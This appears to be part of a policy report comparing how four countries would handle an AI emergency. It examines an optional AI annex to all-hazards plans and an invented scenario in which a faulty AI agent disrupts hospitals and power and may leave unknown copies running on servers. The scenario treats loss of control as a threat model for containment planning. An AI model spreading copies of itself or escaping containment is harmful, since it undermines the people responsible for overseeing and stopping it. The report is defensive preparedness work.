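The main argument for an all-hazards plan is that emergencies with very different causes have similar effects. The UK prepares for "the common consequences that many risks share", according to the UK Government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026), because nobody can predict exactly how a risk will unfold. A hospital that loses its dosing software needs paper charts, more pharmacists and a decision about planned operations, whether the cause is a criminal gang, an AI agent or a bad update. Its managers can start work on these before anyone knows the cause.

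A plan for one hazard can also prepare people for the wrong event. Britain entered 2020 with a pandemic strategy written for influenza, and the Covid-19 inquiry found that the government largely abandoned it. The first inquiry recommendation that the UK Government responded to was for a simpler structure for emergency preparedness as a whole. An AI plan written around today's chatbots could become outdated even faster than the influenza strategy.

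Every new category also creates boundaries to argue about. If criminals use an AI model to lock hospital records in Australia, the cyber security minister currently leads the response and Home Affairs coordinates it. With a separate AI entry, officials would first have to decide how much the AI mattered. As more attackers use AI, that entry could overlap with most of the cyber entry and parts of the energy, health and terrorism entries.

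Germany has already had a dispute of this kind in ordinary lawmaking. In March 2026 the Bundesrat, which represents the Land governments, objected that the federal bill on AI supervision encouraged duplicate structures at the federal and Land levels (Bundestag's *Stellungnahme des Bundesrates und Gegenäußerung der Bundesregierung* (2026)). The two sides had months to exchange written arguments, but officials in an emergency would have only hours to settle such a dispute.

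Existing bodies also have most of the expertise. A hospital pharmacist is more likely than an AI researcher to notice a dangerous dose, and cyber agencies already have staff on duty at night. Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes portfolio agencies and regulators as "best placed" to assess AI harms in their own sectors. A separate AI crisis body would have to recruit from the same small pool of specialists.

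These are good reasons not to build a second emergency system, but the present plans may still not be enough. An all-hazards plan offers little guidance before an incident has any effects, for example while an AI agent is spreading across servers without interrupting a service. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025) proposes arrangements for detecting, escalating and containing this kind of incident, none of which a flood plan would help with.

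What local staff should do also depends partly on the cause. After a faulty update, a hospital should reconnect its computers as soon as the supplier has repaired them. If an AI agent is still active on the network, reconnecting them could let it back in. Staff can switch to paper without knowing the cause, but they need to know it before they go back to using the computers.

Governments already combine the two approaches. The UK Government prepares for consequences that many risks share, but also assigns each risk in its national security assessment to a lead department for planning. Governments therefore have to decide how much AI-specific material to add.

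### What an AI annex would contain

An annex is a short addition to an existing plan. Ministers would keep their powers, and the usual agencies would still run evacuations, hospitals and policing. It would need four things:

- a technical lead, who explains what the model has done and what might stop it, but does not command the response;
- a notification list with a named duty officer in every regional government;
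- a table of possible actions on the AI system, showing who can authorise each one and who must first check what it would disrupt;
- an interim coordinator for events that have not yet had any visible effects.

The last item matters most in loss-of-control cases. In Australia it could simply confirm NEMA's current role as the default leader, and in the UK it could do the same for the Cabinet Office.

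In all four countries, the AI safety or security institute could be the technical lead in a crisis, but Germany's is very new. The National Security Council decided on 8 June 2026 to create it, and a small core team from the federal information security office (BSI) and the Federal Network Agency now operates in Berlin. According to *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute* (Pralle, Frei and colleagues, 2026), the institute will advise the federal government and has no regulatory powers. The Länder have so far been involved mainly by competing to host it.

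Pralle and colleagues warn that developers may refuse to share confidential information with an institute that sits inside two regulators. They therefore suggest that the institute might pass those regulators only general findings, with nothing about a particular developer. That would protect cooperation in ordinary times, but in an emergency a Land health ministry has to know which model is faulty. An annex should settle beforehand what the institute may disclose, and to whom, when lives are at risk.

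*A proposal for an incident regime that tracks and counters threats* (2025) offers a possible starting point for notification. Developers would report to one government agency, which would coordinate emergency containment if necessary and then investigate the cause. A single contact is convenient for a company under pressure, but every region then depends on that agency to pass the warning on. An annex could require the agency to do so within, say, two hours.

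The first notice could be as short as "Check this model's dose recommendations by hand", which would protect patients without revealing anything useful to an attacker. Details of a weakness that has not been fixed could go to fewer people.

American state laws show that a regional government can also get incident reports directly from AI developers. California requires large developers to report within 24 hours if an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. From January 2027, New York will require reports within 72 hours, according to Zhang and colleagues. Ontario or Bavaria would have less leverage over companies in California, but either could ask for a copy of any report about a model its hospitals use.

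A government would still need legal powers like those the Centre for Long-Term Resilience proposes to make an unwilling developer cooperate, but it could add these whichever kind of plan it chose. An annex would also need regular updates to keep details such as duty officers' telephone numbers current. However, officials could agree most of it without new legislation and leave it unused until they needed it. Chatham House recommends similar "off-the-shelf" arrangements for international cooperation on AI, because decision-makers in a crisis have little time to negotiate from scratch.

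### What evidence would favour each option?

| Option | Evidence that would favour it | Evidence so far |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI plan | Officials lose hours deciding who leads, or need a long series of actions that existing plans do not cover | Little, because few cases have tested this |
| Existing plans alone | Officials reach the developer and warn every region promptly without AI-specific instructions | Australia and the UK coordinated fairly well after the CrowdStrike failure, but its cause was soon obvious |
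| AI annex | Local services cope with the effects, but warnings and technical advice reach them late | Delays in the Medicare breach and the Optus outage fit this pattern |

The case for an annex rests mainly on two events, the Optus outage and the Medicare breach, neither of which was a full AI emergency. The outage did not involve an AI model, and the breach left local services with almost nothing to manage.

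Exercises could provide better evidence fairly cheaply. NEMA, for example, could give the same scenario to two groups of Commonwealth and state officials, one with the existing plans and the other with a draft annex. Observers would record how long each group took to agree on a leader, reach the developer and warn every state. The exercises should include at least one scenario in which no service has failed, because existing plans look weakest there. If the group with the annex warned everyone quickly but still could not agree on who should contain the model, Grundy and Sadler's case for a full plan would be much stronger.

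## How would the four countries handle the same AI emergency?

If an AI agent that hospitals use nationwide failed overnight, hospitals and regional health ministries would make the first important decisions in all four countries, mostly under ordinary health law. Differences would emerge over the following day, mainly in whether the central government could order every hospital to disconnect the agent and who could say it was safe to reconnect. None of the four governments appears to have rehearsed such an event, although a German exercise in 2023 came fairly close.

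### An invented case

In this hypothetical case, an American company supplies an AI agent that books hospital appointments, suggests which ambulance to send, and gives switching instructions to electricity distributors' control rooms.

- Hour 0: an update reaches every customer in the country, and the agent begins to issue wrong instructions.
- Hour 6: two regions have lost hospital booking and part of ambulance dispatch. Hospitals elsewhere have noticed only small oddities. Control room staff have caught most of the bad switching instructions, so there have been only short, local power cuts.
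- Hour 12: forged messages in the name of health ministries tell people that ambulances have stopped running.
- Hour 24: the developer has withdrawn the update but cannot say whether copies of the agent are running elsewhere.

The two regions are Ontario and Manitoba in Canada, New South Wales and Queensland in Australia, Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg in Germany, and Scotland and Wales in the United Kingdom.

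No court or government has applied the relevant laws to an event like this. The word "inference" in brackets marks a conclusion that rests only on the wording of a law or an official plan.

| Task | Canada | Australia | Germany | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noticing | Hospitals tell the provincial health ministry, which may tell Ottawa | Hospitals tell the state health department, and the state cyber office if they see a cyber incident | Larger hospitals and distributors warn the BSI under network security law (inference); the developer reports to the European Commission | Health bodies tell the Scottish or Welsh Government; distributors tell UK authorities |
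| Declaring and leading | Each province, under its emergency statute (inference); health or cyber officials lead for Ottawa | Each state, under its emergency statute (inference); PM&C and NEMA settle who coordinates for the Commonwealth | Districts or the Land, under Land disaster law (inference); nobody can declare a national disaster | Scottish and Welsh governments for hospitals, UK energy department for electricity, under Cabinet Office policy |
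| Acting on the AI system | Provinces tell hospitals to stop using it; Ottawa has little power unless it threatens telecommunications (inference) | States tell hospitals to stop using it; the Commonwealth has last-resort powers over critical infrastructure | The Commission can ask the developer to restrict the model, under the AI Act; the BSI can order network protection | Devolved ministers instruct health bodies; UK ministers could order disconnection by emergency regulations (inference) |
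| Handling the effects | Hospitals, municipalities and provinces; Ottawa helps on request | State health, ambulance and police services; NEMA coordinates Commonwealth help | Districts and Länder; federal specialists help under Article 35 | Health bodies, ambulance services and councils, under health law and the Civil Contingencies Act |
| Informing the public | Provinces on care, Ottawa on the national picture | States on care, the Lead Minister for the Commonwealth | Districts and Länder, through the federal warning system | Local responders and devolved governments on care, UK government on electricity |
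| Likeliest overlap or gap | A province waits for Ottawa's analysis while Ottawa waits for a request | State and Commonwealth officials each wait for the other to confirm a common cause | The BSI and a Land ministry give the same hospital different instructions | Both levels claim the lead if the fault might be a cyberattack |

### The first twelve hours

Before hour 6, the main risk is that every government waits. A health official in Toronto who sees trouble in Ontario's hospitals has no particular reason to call Winnipeg. Federal officials in Ottawa would normally help once a province asked, but neither Ontario nor Manitoba knows yet that its problem is unusual. Ambulance dispatchers might notice the pattern first, as South Australia's ambulance service did in the Optus outage.

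Germany has the best formal arrangement for spotting the connection, because hospitals and electricity distributors both report to the BSI. However, they have up to 24 hours to send the first warning, so it could arrive a day into the crisis. The BSI might also not pass the warning on. According to *Cybersicherheit* (2025), a restricted report by the federal audit office (Bundesrechnungshof) that the news site netzpolitik.org published, the BSI and the civil protection office (BBK) had no shared database. The BSI and the energy regulator also stored information about the same electricity companies without coordinating the formats. The ministries replied that a new law would improve the BSI's overview. It has since taken effect, so the problem may now be smaller.

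Deciding who leads is easier within a region than between regions. Ontario's cabinet and the governments of New South Wales and Queensland could each respond to the failed ambulance dispatch without knowing its cause (inference). In Bavaria, a district leader could do so first, and a higher authority could take over when other districts reported the same fault.

Because the emergency affects both hospitals and electricity, more than one national agency has a claim to coordinate the response. In Australia, Home Affairs could call it a cyber incident, while the energy department could point to the power cuts. PM&C's rule is that when several events have converging consequences, it works with NEMA and other officials to choose a coordinating agency. NEMA would probably also convene the National Coordination Mechanism. The Strategist's *Coordinating Australia’s response to natural disasters and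 national crises* describes the mechanism's hub as a place to "de-conflict and synchronise effort", which the two agencies would need to do.

The effects on patients would be the least disputed part of the emergency. Hospitals would go back to paper, and dispatchers would choose ambulances themselves. Both regions might then ask the central government for the same few engineers. A German Bundestag paper says the BBK maintains an overview of the equipment the federal government has given the Länder for disaster protection. This would help a district find a vehicle, but not somebody who understands the AI agent.

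When the forged messages appear at hour 12, the regional health ministry knows whether its ambulances are running, but the central government is more likely to notice the same forgery circulating in several places, so each has a reason to speak first. If Ottawa told all Canadians to ignore messages about ambulances, people in Winnipeg might also ignore Manitoba's genuine notice that part of dispatch was down. It would be safer for the province to write the denial and for Ottawa to repeat it.

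Germany has an advantage here because districts, Länder and the Federation use the same warning system. Officials could tell residents to check it, which would help if the forgers had not also copied its appearance.

### Who gives the all-clear?

By hour 24, hospitals want the agent back because booking on paper is slow and the developer has restored the earlier version. The developer doesn't know whether a hospital that reconnects would be safe or would let a stray copy of the agent into its network.

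The cyber agencies would be the obvious bodies to look for copies, but they can search only where they have access. If a copy on a rented server has no visible effects, a state or province has nothing to report. Queensland might assume the Commonwealth was searching, while the Commonwealth waited for the developer to finish its own search.

Both levels of government could also claim the right to decide when to reconnect. Scottish ministers could allow hospitals to reconnect at hour 26 while the UK energy department advised distributors to wait another day, and both would be acting within their responsibilities (inference). Both decisions could be reasonable, because a hospital may suffer more from losing the agent than a distributor does. But the public would hear conflicting accounts of whether the same product was safe. None of the four countries' published plans appears to name anyone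 to give an all-clear for an AI system.

### Where the countries differ most

UK ministers have the clearest power to make every hospital in the country disconnect the agent. They could do so through emergency regulations, without the devolved governments' consent (inference). But they might rarely need to. If Scottish and Welsh ministers had already told their health bodies to disconnect, a regulation repeating the instruction would probably fail the test of necessity (inference). The power would be more useful against private companies that were still running the agent.

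In Canada, the equivalent step would require a public welfare emergency. Cabinet would have to explain why the provinces could not cope, which would be difficult at hour 6 because Ontario and Manitoba can instruct their own public hospitals (inference). An Australian Prime Minister could obtain a national emergency declaration more easily, but the declaration would not include the power to disconnect a hospital in Brisbane.

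At hour 6, the computers are working and the agent is only giving bad instructions, so Germany's BSI has a weak legal basis for ordering hospitals to disconnect it (inference). At hour 24, there may be unknown copies of the agent on the network, which looks much more like a security incident and strengthens the BSI's case (inference). If the copies threatened telecommunications networks, Canada's Industry Minister could also order the companies that run them to block traffic (inference). In both countries, federal power over the agent could therefore increase just after the regional governments had dealt with the worst of the effects.

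The other large difference is in how the countries would deal with the developer. Germany can rely on the European Commission's powers under the AI Act. Bavaria would benefit from them, but its officials would probably have to reach the Commission through the German federal government, which would involve a third level of government in the response. The other three countries would depend more on the company's cooperation or on help from the US government.

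None of this helps much if the developer doesn't know where the copies are. The best evidence might then be in the records of companies that rent out computers. Australia's Home Affairs department could have an advantage, because its last-resort powers include demanding information from critical data centres. The department would still have to show that no other regulatory system could deal with the incident, which should be easier to show for a private data centre than for a state hospital (inference).

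### If investigators suspect a foreign state

If investigators found signs at hour 30 that a foreign state had tampered with the update, the discovery would matter most in Canada and Germany, but in almost opposite ways.

The tampering could give Canada's Cabinet grounds to declare a public order emergency, if it counts as sabotage, or an international emergency, if it counts as coercion or serious force (inference). An international emergency would let Cabinet take control of the electricity industry, and by relying on the danger to Canada's security, Cabinet could avoid the argument over whether the provinces could handle the crisis themselves (inference). Ottawa could therefore take over the lead on electricity supply from the provinces without Ontario's agreement.

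Suspicion alone might not meet the standard of evidence in the 2026 appeal judgment. Declaring an international emergency would also be poorly suited to dealing with the forged messages, because Cabinet is not allowed to use it to control communication.

In Germany, the Länder would stay in charge of the hospitals even if the federal government believed a foreign government was responsible. Federal intelligence officers and the BSI would do more of the investigating, but identifying a suspect would not be enough to start civil defence. A failure of ambulance dispatch in two regions would probably not meet the test for a state of defence (inference).

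If the Bundestag eventually declared a state of defence, the federal government could give instructions to Bavaria and Baden-Württemberg. This would change the balance of power much more than a declaration in Canada, which leaves the provinces many of their own powers. A state of defence would also be much harder to declare, because the German decision normally starts with a vote, whereas the Canadian Cabinet can declare an emergency first and seek Parliament's confirmation afterwards.

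Tampering would change the response less in the UK and Australia. The UK government would lead in dealing with the cause, because national security is a reserved matter, while Scottish and Welsh ministers would remain responsible for patient care. In Australia, tampering would strengthen Home Affairs' claim to coordinate the response, because it would make the event a fairly clear cyber incident (inference). The states would continue to run their hospitals.

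A suspected foreign attack could make coordination harder in all four countries. Evidence the developer shared openly at hour 20 might become classified by hour 31. A regional health official without the right clearance would then lose access to it but still have to decide whether to reconnect the wards.

### If only one region is affected

Now suppose the developer withdrew the update after only one region (Manitoba, Queensland, Bavaria or Wales) had installed it. The arrangements made for floods would be much more useful, because neighbouring regions would still have working hospitals and staff to lend.

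In Canada, Manitoba's government would have the strongest position of the four. The federal Cabinet could not declare a public welfare emergency until Manitoba indicated that the event exceeded its capacity or authority. The premier could ask for federal engineers without doing so.

Bavaria would also keep the lead. The federal government might have been able to order other Länder to lend police when two Länder were in danger, but it could not do so here, because that power requires a danger to more than one Land. Bavaria could still ask for federal help.

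A Prime Minister who relies on state requests to support a national declaration needs one from each affected state. Here only Queensland is affected, so its request alone would be enough. The harm would still have to be nationally significant, and a few hours of disrupted dispatch in one state might not qualify (inference).

Wales would also lead on its hospitals, but it would have less protection against central intervention than the other three regions. UK ministers could make emergency regulations for Wales alone, over the Welsh Government's objection, if the legal tests were met. They would have little reason to do so while Welsh ministers were acting competently.

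The central government would still have one urgent job, which is to pass Manitoba's warning on to the other provinces. Hospitals in Ontario might be due to install the same update the next morning, and only Manitoba's government would have direct experience of what it did. A warning could prevent the wider emergency.

### Has anyone rehearsed it?

Germany's LÜKEX 23 is the closest known rehearsal for such an emergency. It is part of a series of national crisis exercises that the BBK runs with federal ministries and the Länder. On 27 and 28 September 2023, participants practised keeping government working during an imaginary cyberattack on public administration. More than 60 ministries, agencies and other bodies took part, according to *Krisenmanagement in Deutschland* (2024), and all sixteen Länder were involved.

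The exercise covered several problems from the invented case. More than 200 ministry staff took part in Bavaria, where the scenario included power cuts in hospitals and server rooms, failed traffic lights and trouble with the regional water supply. Some communication channels stopped working, so officials tried satellite radio. These details come from *Herrmann* (2023), a press release by the Bayerische Staatsregierung. In it, Joachim Herrmann, Bavaria's interior minister, said that cooperation with the Federation and the other Länder had worked well.

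Germany's federal auditors, the Bundesrechnungshof, found a fault that Herrmann did not mention. The National Cyber Defence Centre, where German security agencies share information about attacks, raised its alert level at the start of the exercise and told the federal interior ministry's crisis staff. According to the auditors, the crisis staff never directly involved the centre during the two days, so nobody could test the centre's role.

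The ministries replied that the centre has no powers of its own and that its member agencies had taken part according to their legal duties. This answer is reasonable for the response to the attack but less convincing for information, since the centre exists to combine the agencies' separate findings. Herrmann and the auditors could both be right, because he was judging cooperation between governments and they were looking at offices within one government. His verdict is also fairly weak evidence, since he was a minister assessing his own authorities the day after an exercise.

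The auditors also wanted tougher tests. The cyber agencies could choose whether to take part in the LÜKEX exercises, and Germany had never put its whole cyber security system through a compulsory stress test. The auditors counted 77 federal bodies with a role in that system, and in the hypothetical case an official in Stuttgart would have to know which of them to call.

The next LÜKEX, from 4 to 6 November 2026, was about a heatwave and drought. It involved more than 180 organisations, according to ntv's *Bundesweite Krisenübung zu außergewöhnlicher Hitze und Dürre* (2026). StMI's *Herrmann zieht Bilanz zur LÜKEX 26* (2026), a release from Bavaria's interior ministry, reports that Herrmann again found the Bavarian authorities well prepared. The exercise gave officials practice in working together, but heat builds up over days and can be forecast, and officials would have neither that time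 nor that warning with an AI agent that had unknown copies.

Australia holds a national exercise every year. Exercise Convergence, from 26 to 28 May 2025, brought together more than 300 people from all levels of government, companies and charities to deal with several crises at once (NEMA's *Collaborative crisis management* (2025)). NEMA's *Exercise Convergence* lists cyber incidents among its examples for the scenario. Participants also practised giving the public timely and consistent messages (Plant Health Australia's *Strengthening biosecurity through national crisis planning*), which would be useful at hour 12.

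More than 250 people joined the following year's Exercise Nexus, which began on 4 June 2026, about two weeks before an OpenAI agent entered the Medicare portal. The Department of Home Affairs' *Testing Australia’s National Disaster Response and Resilience Capabilities* (2026) says NEMA wanted to test how quickly agencies agreed on priorities, shared information and made decisions under uncertainty. Agencies would need these skills in the first six hours of the invented case. NEMA doesn't appear to have published detailed findings from either exercise, so it is hard to tell how well the participants did. The public descriptions do not mention AI.

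Smaller Australian exercises concentrate on cyber incidents. The National Office of Cyber Security's *Cyber Security Preparedness Exercises* (2025) describes exercises in which government and company staff talk through decisions, including how to manage harm outside the computer system. The office leaves technical skills to other exercises. A hospital could learn from such a discussion whom to call in Canberra, but not whether anyone could find a hidden copy of an AI agent.

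Lessons from these exercises may not be shared widely. PM&C expects agencies to share outcomes with other Commonwealth agencies "where appropriate", and its guidance on this point does not mention the states. The counter-terrorism exercise programme is a better model, because the Commonwealth manages it in partnership with the states and territories. An AI exercise run the same way would give Queensland a say in what the scenario tested.

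The Cabinet Office directs the United Kingdom's National Exercising Programme, according to its *Exercising Best Practice Guidance* (2024). The United Kingdom rehearsed a nationwide power cut in Exercise Mighty Oak in 2023 and a pandemic in Exercise Pegasus in 2025. Canadian electricity companies take part in GridEx, a North American exercise that simulates attacks on the power grid. Each exercise covers part of the invented case, but neither country appears to have published the results of a national exercise about an AI failure.

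In 2024 the United States' cyber security agency, CISA, held a discussion exercise about an AI security incident, focusing on how government agencies, companies and international participants share information. SecurityWeek reported that CISA planned to use the lessons to write a guide to working together in such an incident, then test the guide with AI companies and with infrastructure operators that already use AI. Including the operators matters because at hour 6 a hospital or an electricity distributor, unlike the developer, would know how long it could manage without the agent.
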